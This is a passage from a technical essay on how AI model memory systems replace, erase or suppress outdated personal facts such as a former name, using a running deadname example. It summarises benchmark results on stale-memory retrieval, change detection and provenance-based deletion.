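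Errors about identity also occur on companion apps. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed users' posts about Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 693 posts (about 3%) concerned how the bot referred to the user's identity. Some praised the bot for getting it right, but users frequently reported mistakes, and one described having to correct the bot constantly. One cause was the bot confusing the user with its own character, which is unrelated to stale memory.

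### Does it matter that the speaker is a machine?

A deadname can convey rejection when a parent uses it, but not when a program does. In *The Price to Pay for Being Yourself*, a study of non-binary and genderqueer youth, a participant called Luca described the hurt of "not being seen by your family, who should be close to you". Participants often let misgendering pass when they understood it as habit. An assistant that reads "Daniel" from an old note is not rejecting Dana and has no relationship with Dana to betray. On this view, an assistant can do less harm than studies of families and schools would suggest.

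The objection has some force, but the platform studies are evidence against a strong version of it. Facebook's tagging feature had no opinion of the woman whose deadname it suggested, and she was still distressed. Several people in Pinter and colleagues' interviews saw the platform as careless, as if it ought to have known better. A conversational assistant seems more likely than a photo feature to provoke that reaction, because it talks and because the user may have explicitly told it the right name. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT keeps misgendering me*, a user wrote that ChatGPT kept using the wrong gender after they had clearly set the right one, and that it felt like "erasing who I am". They said they had lately felt depressed. One person's account cannot show what caused the depression. But an error is harder to excuse as habit when it continues after a correction, whether a person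 or an assistant makes it.

In any case, the objection applies only to distress. A recruiter who reads "Daniel" in an application learns the same thing whether a person or a program typed it.

### What prevention would cost

The same forum post also supports giving assistants memory. The assistant had treated the user correctly for two months, and the user was hurt when that stopped. In *Barriers to quality healthcare among transgender and gender nonconforming adults*, about a quarter of respondents said that medical staff had deadnamed or misgendered them, in some cases after several requests to stop. An assistant that learns the right name once and keeps using it would spare people from having to ask repeatedly. OpenAI puts this first in its description of good memory, where a user says something once and the assistant carries it into later chats.

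Some people use chatbots to work out who they are. One Character.AI user, already questioning his gender, asked the bots to call him "he" to see how it felt, and found it "amazing". A bot that didn't remember this from one day to the next would have been less useful to him. But he might not want an assistant to mention it while his family was looking at the screen.

Avoiding names altogether can also bother users. Some users found it creepy in 2025 when ChatGPT used their names, but in December 2026, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reported complaints from others that it had stopped doing so unless asked. OpenAI said it had overcorrected after telling an earlier model to use names less often, and began rolling out a fix.

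*PersistBench* measures this trade-off. In one experiment, the researchers inserted only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% cut average leakage from 50% to 0, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, leaving the assistant with practically no memory. Having a second model choose the memories changed both rates less. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%.

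Correcting one person's name when she asks seems justified even if the average distress is mild, because exposure has severe consequences for a few users and the company cannot tell in advance who they are. The evidence of harm would probably not justify the much larger step of severely limiting the assistant's memory for everyone, even if that were the only way to stop it from saying "Daniel." Most users have no discarded name, and nobody knows how often those who do would see it again.

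The note itself has to change, because better relevance filters will not keep the old name from coming back. Models struck the best balance in the benchmark when instructed to distinguish directly relevant memories from contextually relevant and irrelevant ones, but "User's name is Daniel" would count as directly relevant whenever Dana wrote a cover letter.

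## Replacing an old fact with a new one

Suppose Dana types "My name is Dana now" into a chat. This correction is unusually clear because she gives the new value and implies that an old one no longer applies. The memory system still has to handle the entry "User's name is Daniel", and how it does so affects its answers to later questions about both the present and the past.

### Append, overwrite, or close the old entry

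Some systems append the new fact, such as "User's name is Dana", and leave the old entry unchanged. Others overwrite the old entry with the new one. A third design marks the old entry as no longer current, usually by giving it an end date, and adds a new one.

| | Append | Overwrite | Close and open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the store | "Daniel" and "Dana", both apparently current | "Dana" | "Daniel, until June" and "Dana, from June" |
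| "Sign this letter for me" | Either name | Dana | Dana, if the search respects the end date |
| "Which name is on my old certificate?" | Either name | Dana, or no answer | Daniel |
| If the update was a mistake | The right name is still there | The right name is gone | The system can reopen the old entry |

A mistaken update could come from a short story that Dana wants help with, if its narrator says "My name is Max now".

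Zep, a memory system for AI agents, stores facts in a temporal knowledge graph. People, places and things are points in the graph, and facts are links between them, each with a period of validity. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep marks the old link invalid but keeps it, much as Engram does. Mem0 has overwritten old entries at some times and appended new ones at others.

### Why search cannot tell the two names apart

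The simplest design appends the new fact and keeps the old one, but then the search step has to rank the new one higher. If Dana asks what to print on her conference badge, "User's name is Daniel" and "User's name is Dana" match her question about equally well, because both are about the user's name and the question contains neither name. Which one comes first then depends on small differences in wording.

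*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often this replacement fails on real facts. It uses 892 Wikidata facts that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team, a politician's party or a person's employer. Murshed turned each version of a fact into a short sentence and added the sentences to the store in time order. Each question was about the present value but did not name it, as in "Which team does he currently play for?" The "current" answer was Wikidata's value for the final year, so the tested systems could not influence the label.

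On the 468 facts that Murshed set aside for testing, a search by cosine similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current version first for 46.4%. Most of the facts had only two versions, so this is about what random choice would give. A search that matched words did worse, ranking an outdated version first for 59.2% of the questions.

An obvious remedy is to favour newer entries, but Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, prove that similarity and age are not enough. Let σ be an entry's similarity to the question and Δt its age, and suppose the system ranks entries by some formula

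s = φ(σ, Δt).

A formula that ranks entries only by similarity and age will always get some histories wrong, because two histories can match on both measures but need different rankings. For example, one user says "I'm Daniel" and later "I'm Dana", while another says "I'm Samira" and later "I'm Sam at work". The first user no longer goes by Daniel, but the second still needs Samira on a passport form. The system has to record whether the newer statement replaced the older one, because it cannot work this out from the scores.

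### What the fixes cost

The simplest fix in StaleBench takes the two best matches and puts the more recent one first. This raised the share of questions for which the current version ranked first from 46% to 93%. But the old version stays in the results, just below the new one, so the model still receives both. Murshed therefore gave two open models each method's top five sentences, with and without the year beside each sentence, and scored their answers.

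| Method | Current version ranked first | Qwen2.5 14B correct, no years | GLM-4.6 correct, no years | Qwen2.5 14B correct, with years | GLM-4.6 correct, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 46% | 56% | 61% | 96% | 96% |
| Newer of the top two first | 93% | 33% | 68% | 96% | 94% |
| Overwrite, matching on the full name | 97% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

When years were left out, the fix that doubled the quality of the ranking made Qwen's answers much worse. A cleaner comparison suggests that the leftover old sentences were the cause. Two of Murshed's methods ranked the same sentence first for all 468 questions and differed only in whether older versions could appear below it. Qwen answered 98% of the questions correctly without the older versions and 33% with them.

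*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with prompts of equal size. Each of 74 questions came with four numbered statements, one of which held the newest answer, and the instructions explained that higher numbers replace lower ones. A small Qwen2.5 model and the larger Qwen3 14B both scored 100% when the other three statements were unrelated. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete answer lowered their scores to 44.6% and 87.8%, respectively. The "new" facts were often false, such as Thomas Kyd having written *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models' general knowledge may have favoured the old answer. Models have no general knowledge of Dana's name, so they might be less likely to answer "Daniel".

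Adding years almost removed the problem in StaleBench, with almost no overhead. Dating every note may be the best low-effort improvement to Dana's record, but the dates must be right. When Murshed shuffled them, the method that puts newer sentences first fell from 93% to 48%. Shuffling the dates did not affect overwriting, which depends on order of arrival, but overwriting fell from 97% to 47% when the sentences arrived in random order.

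Facts can arrive out of order. If Dana connects an old inbox after correcting her name, or imports memories from another assistant, "Daniel" arrives last, and a system that always keeps the latest arrival will restore it. The system can prevent this by overwriting only when the incoming item has a later date. Comparing dates doesn't help with the letter her bank sends to Daniel next week, because that letter is newer than her correction, so the system also has to consider who wrote it.

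Both overwriting and closing also require recognising that two sentences describe the same fact. Matching on the full name ranked the current version first in 97% of cases when every sentence used the full name, but in only 17% when later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Matching by embeddings fell from 86% to 51%. With a table of known short forms, the figure was 78%. Murshed also had GLM-4.6 group the sentences without a list of names. It reached 85% with full names and 46% with short forms, mainly because it did not merge sentences that belonged together.

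When the matching was good, closing entries was exactly as accurate as overwriting them but took about twice the storage (995 entries against 467). With the more error-prone embedding match, closing entries was slightly less accurate, but the system could still recover facts it had wrongly replaced. For something as consequential as a name, the extra storage seems worthwhile, unless the user wants the old name erased.

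StaleBench has no cases in which the subject's own name changes, and these are harder. If Dana used to be called Daniel, a system that files facts by name must link the two names before it can use "Dana's allergy test came back negative" to update "Daniel is allergic to penicillin". A table of aliases would provide that link, but it is also the record that someone hiding from an abuser most needs erased. An assistant can avoid this problem for its own user by filing everything under the user's account, but an assistant used by Dana's brother can identify her only by name.

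Shipped systems can lose an update even after detecting it. Murshed ran several on 150 of the facts:

- Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, correctly closed outdated links in 157 of 179 cases. Its default search then ignored the end dates, so the current version came first only 35% of the time, less often than with plain similarity search. Putting valid links first raised this to 83%.
- Mem0's older release, 0.1.118, compared new statements with stored ones and could update or delete them. In release 2.0.11, the normal route into memory only adds. After hearing about a cyclist's old team and then his new one, it kept both and ranked the old one first.
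- ERASE, a research method that Murshed rebuilt from its description, has a model rewrite or delete the stored facts closest to each new statement. With GLM-4.6 it reached 95%. With the smaller Qwen model it also deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention.

This test was small and covered particular versions, which the developers may have changed since. Still, "handles updates" on a feature list is weak evidence that Dana will see the right name.

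### Recognising a change and acting on it

Chao and colleagues built STALE to test whether an assistant notices a change that the user reveals only in passing, and whether it then uses the new information. Each of the 400 scenarios places an old statement and a newer, incompatible one in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The 104 attributes covered include marital status, religion and citizenship, but not names or gender.

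Every scenario comes with three questions, which makes 1,200 in all. Take a user who once described life with her husband and now mentions that she is dividing the furniture with her ex. The questions might be:

- **State resolution:** "Is the user still married?"
- **Premise resistance:** "Since the user is married, what should she plan for her anniversary?"
- **Implicit policy adaptation:** "Can you help me plan my summer holiday?" The user mentions neither the marriage nor its end, but a good answer depends on knowing about both.

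In half of the scenarios, the old and new statements concern the same attribute. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. The first three score columns below cover only the same-attribute scenarios, and the last column covers all scenarios.

| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the old premise | Acts on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 55% |
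| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 16% |
| LightMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 1% | 24% | 18% |
| Zep, with GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| CUPMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 78% | 32% | 68% |

Models that could identify a fact as out of date often still went along with a question that assumed it was true, and they also failed to use the new fact without being prompted. Failed retrieval explains only part of this. LightMem, a memory system, found the new evidence for about three-quarters of the questions with a false premise, but still answered 99% of those questions wrong. The problem began when LightMem stored the new statement. It retrieved the conflicting old memory in 60.5% of cases, but the model classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

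CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, does most of its processing when a new conversation arrives, before any question is asked. A model looks for anything that might change the user's situation, then decides whether to keep each old entry that could be affected, mark it stale, replace it or treat it as unknown. It also checks related areas of life, so news of a move prompts a check of the user's commute. At question time, the system treats only active entries as facts and blocks questions that rest on stale ones. CUPMem raised the overall score from 9% to 68% with the same underlying model.

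CUPMem costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, and depends on a fixed, hand-written list of attributes. Its 68% score on STALE may also be somewhat high. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt CUPMem on a different model and got 52%, though their scoring differed slightly. In the original test, CUPMem recognised 91% of the changes but acted on only 32%.

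For Dana, these scores are probably too pessimistic in one respect, because STALE excludes explicit corrections such as "My name is Dana now." The models it tested also date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have come out since. But scale alone may not be enough. *Supersede* (2026), a test of whether agents keep their memory up to date when its size is limited, found that agents could read updates but failed to maintain them, and that the gap between the two grew as conversations got longer. In its tests, neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap, while training a small open model on the task nearly doubled that model's accuracy.

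The scoring in STALE is also poorly suited to identity facts. A judge model checks whether each answer shows awareness of the conflict and of the user's new situation. Dana wants a letter signed "Dana" with no comment. The judge could give that letter a lower score than a reply that brings up "Daniel" to explain that the name has changed.

### When one change should alter other facts

A new name should change Dana's email signature and the way the assistant greets her. A divorce may change the user's emergency contact, the name stored under "partner", and perhaps a surname. Nearly every system did worse on STALE's scenarios in which a change to one attribute affects another. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 69% of them, compared with 92% when both statements concerned the same attribute.

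Updating too much is also a risk. A new name often comes with new pronouns, but some people change one and keep the other. Wang and colleagues designed a system, StateGraph, to make such distinctions. For each pair of entries that might be connected, it prompts a model to judge whether the second would still hold if the first no longer did and everything else stayed the same. The answer determines what the system does when the first entry changes.

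| Entry in Dana's record | Dependence on "User's name is Daniel" | What StateGraph's rule would do |
|---|---|---|
| Signs emails "Best, Daniel" | Strict, since the entry fails without the old name | Mark it out of date |
| Uses he/him | Weak, since the name was only a hint | Mark it uncertain |
| Works in logistics | None | Leave it alone |
| Publishes articles as Daniel, confirmed by Dana last week | Strict at first, but now independently supported | Keep it |

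The examples are hypothetical, and a model might sort them differently. The "uncertain" label makes the scheme attractive for pronouns because it lets the assistant wait or ask.

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases they had written themselves, using an F1 score, which penalises both missed entries and wrongly flagged ones. When the affected entry was one step from the change, StateGraph scored 83, Zep 67 and Mem0 65. At three or more steps, StateGraph scored 75, while Zep fell to 35 and Mem0 to 31. When the researchers replaced the graded rule with one that marked every connected entry out of date, wrongly invalidated entries rose from 5% to 25%. With so few cases and no significance tests, the size of these gaps is uncertain. But the danger of invalidating too much seems real, since an assistant could forget Dana's job because it had learned it from Daniel's CV.

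*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) offers a stricter test of what to revise. Many memories may descend from a corrected fact, but only some give a different answer after the correction. If F_v(X) is the right answer for a derived memory v, given source facts X, then v needs repair only when

F_v(X before) ≠ F_v(X after).

Repairing only the derived memories whose conclusions change works for a travel budget or a schedule, but it is too narrow for a deadname. The memory "Daniel prefers trains to flying" gives the same travel advice before and after the name change, so it would not be repaired, even though it contains the old name. A system that replaces a name has to check the wording of derived memories as well as their conclusions.

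### Checking the answer before the user sees it

If the memory is right but the behaviour is still wrong, the assistant can check each draft before sending it. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, argue that ordinary fact-checking is poorly suited to catching these errors, because it starts from what the draft states and a stale assumption often goes unstated. For example, an assistant may fill a holiday plan with dinners for two because it assumes the user is still married, without saying so. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts in this way, it caught the stale assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and in every answer to a question with a false premise, but in 38% of answers to open-ended requests.

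StateAuditor lists the facts about the user that have changed and checks whether the assistant's draft reply fits the current value of each. A model proposes the changes, with a quotation for the old value and one for the new. Ordinary code then confirms that both quotations appear in memory and that the new one has the later date. If the draft conflicts with a confirmed change, a model rewrites it.

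On STALE, answers based on retrieval alone scored 39.5%. An earlier version of StateAuditor, without the confirmed changes, scored 68.6%, and the full system scored 73.6%. Nearly all of that last gain of 5.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.2) came from open-ended requests and false premises. To test whether the extra computation explained the gain, Sun and He ran a version with the same evidence and number of model calls but without the step that proposes and confirms changes. It scored 69.2%, so that step accounts for most of the gain. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, however, the system brought no improvement.

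The full version costs about $0.34 per scenario and adds about five seconds to a reply. In tests without any conflict, it still rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly by adding a question to confirm something about the user. Between 56% and 94% of these questions were unnecessary, depending on which model judged them. A version that only repairs answers, without adding such questions, rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE. That version looks much better for identity facts, because a user who has told her assistant her name does not want it to keep checking.

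Two other features of StateAuditor would need to change before anyone used it for names. When it repairs an answer, it adds a sentence acknowledging the update, which could show the name "Daniel" again. Its code also checks where a quotation came from and when, but not what it means. Sun and He tested it on 290 false changes, in which a newer statement did not really replace the older one, and it accepted all of them. If Dana pasted an old email signed "Daniel" into a recent message, StateAuditor might accept that as a name change too.

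### Fixed rules or the model's judgment

The simplest rule is to use the newest statement. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, compared this rule with letting the model choose, on a benchmark of numbered facts where a higher number means a newer fact. GPT-4o-mini answered 67% of questions correctly when it worked straight from the retrieved facts. It got 76% when it first listed the facts that matched the question and then picked the newest, and 78% when code picked from the list instead. Most of the gain came from making the list, and the model was nearly as good as the code at choosing from it. In a test on chat histories with ordinary timestamps, the version with code got 26 of 45 questions right and the direct approach got 29, a difference too small to be reliable. A rule is cheaper and easier to inspect, but it does not seem to be much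 more accurate.

The rule works only when a newer statement is meant to replace an older one. In Mullick and Tüzün's system, "moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", while "thinking about moving to London" does not. Similarly, "I'm thinking of going by Dana" should not replace the user's stored name. The system sorts facts into 11 categories, including identity, health and preferences, and applies fixed rules to each. On the researchers' own benchmark, it passed 77% of questions, compared with 61% for Mem0. Removing the categories and keeping simpler rules for expiry and replacement barely changed the number of correct answers but doubled the share of made-up answers, from 12% to 24%.

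A language model still assigns the categories, and fixed rules will apply its mistakes consistently. Entries in this system lose weight with age, with a half-life of 19 days for identity facts and 6 days for preferences. Suppose the model files "Name is Daniel" under identity and, two years later, files "Prefers to be called Dana" under preferences. The system may treat these as different attributes, in which case the new entry does not replace the old one. After *d* more days, the weights due to age alone are

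2^(−(730 + d)/19) for "Daniel" and 2^(−d/6) for "Dana".

"Dana" starts with a much higher weight, but that weight falls faster, and after about 11 months the old name has the higher weight. Both weights are tiny by then, and the real system also considers how often it uses an entry, so this exact reversal is unlikely. But a rule that works for food preferences can cause serious errors when a model misclassifies a name as a preference.

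Sometimes the evidence does not settle which value is right. *MoM* (2026) tested this with two conflicting reports about where an object was, followed by a check that showed which was right. A store that recorded both reports and marked them as disputed gave the right answer after the check 97.9% of the time. Graphiti usually chose one report as soon as the second arrived, and was right after the check 39.3% of the time. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a resolver that uses no language model. The paper reports that the resolver made 68% fewer wrong overwrites on one benchmark and 45% fewer on another than a rule that always keeps the latest entry, but it also left more cases undecided.

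For an identity fact, the user would normally have to decide those cases, but models are not good at asking. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested models on conflicts that the stored memories cannot resolve and found that seeking clarification was their main weakness. StateAuditor had the opposite fault of asking too often, so the difficulty seems to be knowing when a question is worth interrupting the user.

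A user who goes by Sam at work and Samira at home has two current names, so neither should replace the other. *MemConflict* (2026) includes cases where the right value depends on the circumstances, and it grades whether an answer uses the value that fits. A model with access to the context, such as whether it is drafting a work email or a birthday card, is more likely to use the right name than a rule that allows only one current name.

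When a user states a new name outright, a fixed rule seems better than judgment. The system can close the old entry immediately and prevent later emails or imported files from reopening it. Judgment is more useful for changes that nobody has announced, such as a separation. The assistant could wrongly record that a marriage has ended because of one bad week, so it should mark the entry as uncertain and ask only when the answer matters.

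## Erasing a fact, and hiding it instead

Dana may want "Daniel" erased rather than replaced, and adding an entry with her current name leaves the other copies of the old one in place. To erase the name, the system has to remove the message in which she gave it and everything the assistant later wrote with that message in its context. Suppression instead keeps the fact in storage and tries to stop the assistant from mentioning it. Suppression is easier to build and is sometimes what a user wants, but it gives a much weaker guarantee.

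### How far one message spreads

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, defines erasure by what the model had in its prompt each time it replied. Number the messages in a chat so that the user writes the odd ones and the assistant the even ones, and let context(m) be the set of messages in the prompt when the model wrote reply m. A message taints every reply that had it in context, every reply that had one of those replies in context, and so on. The dependence set of a message m contains m and everything it taints:

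Dep(m) = {m} ∪ ⋃ Dep(m′), taken over all replies m′ with m ∈ context(m′).

The set Dep(m) contains m, the replies that used it, the replies that used those, and so on until there are no more to add. Erasing m from a history means removing everything in Dep(m) and keeping everything else.

In Ohrimenko's example, a user writes "I live in Paris" (message 1) and the model answers "Got it. You're in Paris" (message 2). Three more questions and replies follow. Suppose the software gives the model only the earlier messages that matter for each question:

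| Reply | Messages in its context | Tainted by message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1, 7 | Yes |

The dependence set of message 1 is {1, 2, 4, 8}. A search for the stated fact would find only messages 1 and 2, but a reader could still work out where the user lives from replies 4 and 8.

Chat software commonly includes the latest messages in every prompt, which makes the set much larger. If each reply has the previous exchange in its context, reply 6 depends on reply 4 and reply 8 on reply 6, so the set becomes {1, 2, 4, 6, 8}. After a thousand messages, it would contain every reply the assistant had written, including those unrelated to Paris.

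Limiting the model to a few recent messages does not stop information from passing from one reply to later ones. When Ohrimenko gave GPT-4.1 nano only the latest five messages, reply 8 still revealed the location. Message 1 was no longer among those five, but reply 4 had carried the information forward. Her paper lists the same four messages as tainted in this case. By her definition, reply 6 is also tainted, because message 1 was still inside its window.

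A summary has a similar effect because it depends on every message it drew on and taints every reply whose prompt includes it. If Dana's message from two years ago went into a summary that the software has added to her prompts ever since, strict erasure would remove nearly everything the assistant has written for her, including unrelated replies such as the soup recipes.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much a system loses this way. If it forgets a random share *p* of all messages, a note that drew on *f* messages survives with a probability of about

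(1 − p)^f.

When *p* is 1%, a note written from four messages survives 96% of the time, and a note written from a hundred survives 37% of the time. The experimental results were close to the formula's predictions. With a 7-billion-parameter model writing the memory of ten long conversations, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 3.8% of the notes when the model wrote from four messages at a time and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. Notes written from fewer messages also led to better answers, so making later deletion easier does not seem to reduce quality.

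Ohrimenko's definition is deliberately strict. It counts anything in the prompt, even if the model didn't use it. She also suggests looser versions that count only direct use, or only the messages that influenced a reply most, but an estimate of influence can be wrong. Ameur and colleagues also considered recording only the three messages most similar to each note, but they point out that the note may contain a detail from a fourth. For a name, software can simply check whether a tainted recipe contains "Daniel" and keep the recipe if it doesn't. That check would be much less reliable for a health condition, which can shape a reply without appearing in it.

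### Tracking what came from what

Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, sits between the user and the model. It has a store of past messages and a provenance graph, which records the messages that went into each reply. The model itself keeps no memory. When the user sends an ordinary message, DeLLM does the following:

1. It searches the store for up to five earlier messages whose cosine similarity to the new one is above 0.25.
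2. It sends the model only those messages and the new one, in a fresh session.
3. It saves the new message and the reply.
4. It draws an arrow in the graph to the reply from every message that was in the prompt.

When the user asks it to delete something, the steps are different:

1. It searches the store for messages that match the request.
2. It follows the arrows from each match to every reply they lead to, which gives the dependence set.
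3. It removes all of these messages from the store and the graph.
4. It does not save the request, because "Forget that I live in Paris" would otherwise put the fact back into the history.

In the example, the arrows from message 1 lead to replies 2, 4 and 8. Keeping the context small, as in step 1 of the first list, limits the number of arrows. For systems that also write summaries, Ohrimenko proposes recording each summary's sources in the same graph and, when a source is deleted, rewriting the summary from the remaining ones. Dana's summary would then lose her old name and keep her projects, though strict erasure would still remove the replies that had used the old summary.

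### What the tests found

Ohrimenko's most natural test used 100 invented people. Each user gave the assistant ten statements about themselves and made five requests that relied on those statements. The user then asked the system to delete one statement, and a judge model scored answers about that fact and three others. A harder test used TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors. The user asked the system to delete 40 facts about two authors and kept 400 facts about 20 others.

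The table gives the accuracy of answers about the deleted facts. A model without any memory shows how often guessing succeeds.

| Model | System | Persona facts, before → after | Author facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | No memory | 1% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Memory, with a request to forget | 100% → 96% | 75% → 70% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | DeLLM | 100% → 2.5% | 95% → 27.5% |
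| GPT-5 nano | No memory | 1.7% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | Memory, with a request to forget | 100% → 98.5% | 89% → 95% |
| GPT-5 nano | DeLLM | 100% → 2.5% | 92.5% → 37.5% |

After deletion, DeLLM did about as well as a model that had never had the information. Asking a model with memory to forget a fact had almost no effect, even though its instructions were to remove things on request. The fact stayed in the conversation history, along with the request to forget it.

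In one case recall rose, from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko attributes this to the request repeating the fact and moving it closer to the question that follows. This is plausible, but with 40 facts, six points is only two or three questions, so the rise could be chance, and it is more informative that recall did not fall.

DeLLM can lose accuracy because it sees only a small part of the past. On a set of fixed conversations that fit easily into the prompt, it answered 79% of questions correctly with GPT-4.1 nano and 69% with GPT-5 nano, compared with 84% and 76% when the same models had the whole conversation. On the longer author data, DeLLM did better than full memory. Deleting one fact did not hurt answers about the others in either test.

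Deletion by similarity, the obvious cheap alternative, did hurt them. This method skips the graph and deletes every message whose similarity to the request is above a cutoff. Ohrimenko tried it on 20 of the invented people:

- With a cutoff of 0.4, the model still answered about half of the questions about the deleted fact.
- With a cutoff of 0.2, that fell to 9%, but accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%.
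- To delete as thoroughly as DeLLM, the method needed a cutoff of 0.1, which left accuracy on the other facts at 25.8%.

The right cutoff also varied with the data, so a designer could not pick one that works for every user. On the fixed conversations, a cutoff of 0.4 left 18% of the deleted answers, not far above the 13% for a model without memory. Dana's request would also match "User's name is Dana" very closely, so a low cutoff would probably delete her new name as well as her old one.

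Two other studies also found that deletion has to include the copies. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had received a secret code with matched agents that never had. When they deleted the message but left the summary, a single question recovered the code in 68% of cases on one test set and 64% on another, but never recovered it from the matched agents. When they also removed or rebuilt every summary that had used the message, recovery fell to zero. The summaries copied messages word for word, which may be why the recovery rates are so high. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that about 20% of summary copies remained recoverable when only the raw text was deleted, and none when the copies were deleted too, although that test had only 50 cases.

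A model can recover a fact even when no complete copy of it survives. Saleh and colleagues also stored the codes in three labelled parts, with a known rule for joining them. Three small models rebuilt the full code in 62% to 99% of cases. A model can rebuild a full former name in the same way, from a first name in one note and a surname in another.

Commercial assistants can fail in the same ways. In August 2026, Ohrimenko told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget that fact, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the fact disappeared from "Saved memories" and Copilot said it would not retain it. Copilot then referred to the fact because it was still in the chat history.

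Her Gemini example was the closest to the Paris conversation. She deleted the messages that mentioned Paris but left a reply about swimming in the Seine and another recommending the Louvre. When she then asked for a paragraph for a job application, Gemini gave Paris as the applicant's preferred city. A provenance graph would have flagged both replies. She reported the behaviour to the companies, which acknowledged it. These are single demonstrations, and measuring how often such products leak a deleted fact takes systematic audits.

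### Clues, vague requests and backups

DeLLM's arrows lead only to the model's replies. If the user had also written "I usually run next to the river Seine", no arrow would connect "I live in Paris" to that message, because it isn't a reply. The message would remain after the deletion and reveal the location.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested how much such clues reveal. They invented 456 secrets and placed them in conversations averaging 2,893 messages. One secret is that a company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. A user states this outright, but a contract, a company filing and a remark about a dinner together also imply it. No single clue was enough to recover a secret.

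The researchers deleted the message that stated each secret and everything derived from it, which is roughly what DeLLM does. A model that had to rely on the assistant's own search still recovered 17% to 77% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model. When the researchers gave the same model all the surviving clues, it recovered 85% to 99%. An assistant that can't answer a question about a deleted fact may therefore still hold everything needed to answer it, and a differently worded question could reveal the fact.

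To forget a secret completely, a system has to delete the statement D and also break every group of clues that implies it. If 𝒮 is the collection of the smallest such groups, a deletion X works only when

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every group S in 𝒮.

This takes few extra deletions, three on average and never more than five, but the system has to find the right ones. Zhang and colleagues let a model choose ten more messages to delete from the top twenty search results, and between 39% and 76% of the secrets could still be recovered. The main problem was the search. The twenty results held only about half of the clues, because a remark about a dinner is not much like a request to forget a contract. Widening the search to sixty results lowered recovery by another 12.5 to 23.9 points.

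The conversations were built to contain these trails, so the percentages do not show how often real secrets leave one. Dana's risk depends on what she wants forgotten. Few clues would reveal the name "Daniel" itself, apart from an old email address or a nickname such as "Dan". Many more could reveal that she changed her name, such as a question about updating a passport or a request to reword an old reference. The same is true of a religion or a marriage, which shows up throughout a person's calendar.

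Vague requests are another weak point. Ohrimenko's tests assumed that the user specifies which message to delete. "Forget my old name" doesn't identify a message or make clear whether Dana wants to delete the CV as well. DeLLM also deletes whole messages, so if she introduced herself and described her career in one long message, both would disappear. Splitting messages into sentences would preserve the career history, but the system would then have to work out which sentences depend on each other. Ohrimenko suggests that the system list everything it intends to remove, explain why, and ask for confirmation. This seems right for an irreversible deletion, though Dana would have to read her old name many times in the list.

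The tests also used small, low-cost models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano. A stronger model might respect a request to forget more often, but it would probably also be better at piecing together clues. The graph should matter just as much for a stronger model, since it controls what reaches the model.

Ohrimenko's definition does not require physical deletion. A system may mark a message as unavailable and never put it in a prompt again. This keeps the message from resurfacing but does not protect it if someone obtains the files, a stronger threat that Ameur and colleagues studied. Deleted text can survive in backups and in unused parts of a database. When they read Mem0's code, they found that deleting a memory wrote its old text into a history table.

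The storage scheme Linera encrypts every note with a key that the system can compute only from the keys of the messages the note was derived from. To forget a message, the system destroys its ability to compute that message's key. This makes every note derived from the message unreadable, including copies in backups, without the system having to find them. In a test with 71 planted secrets, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when every item had its own independent key, and none with Linera. No storage scheme can remove a fact that the user repeated in another message, that someone copied out beforehand, or that is already in the model's weights, where erasing it would require unlearning.

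### A rule that contains what it hides

Suppression leaves all of this material in place. ChatGPT's memory summary has an option called "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting its source. Users can also make the request in their own words, and OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of an instruction ChatGPT should remember.

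To follow that instruction next month, the system has to keep the name "Stan" somewhere. Likewise, a note that reads "Never call the user Daniel" stores "Daniel". If the software adds the note to every prompt, the name enters conversations where it would not otherwise have come up. Anyone who opens Dana's memory page learns her old name and also that she wants to hide it, a wish that the entry "User's name is Daniel" would not have revealed.

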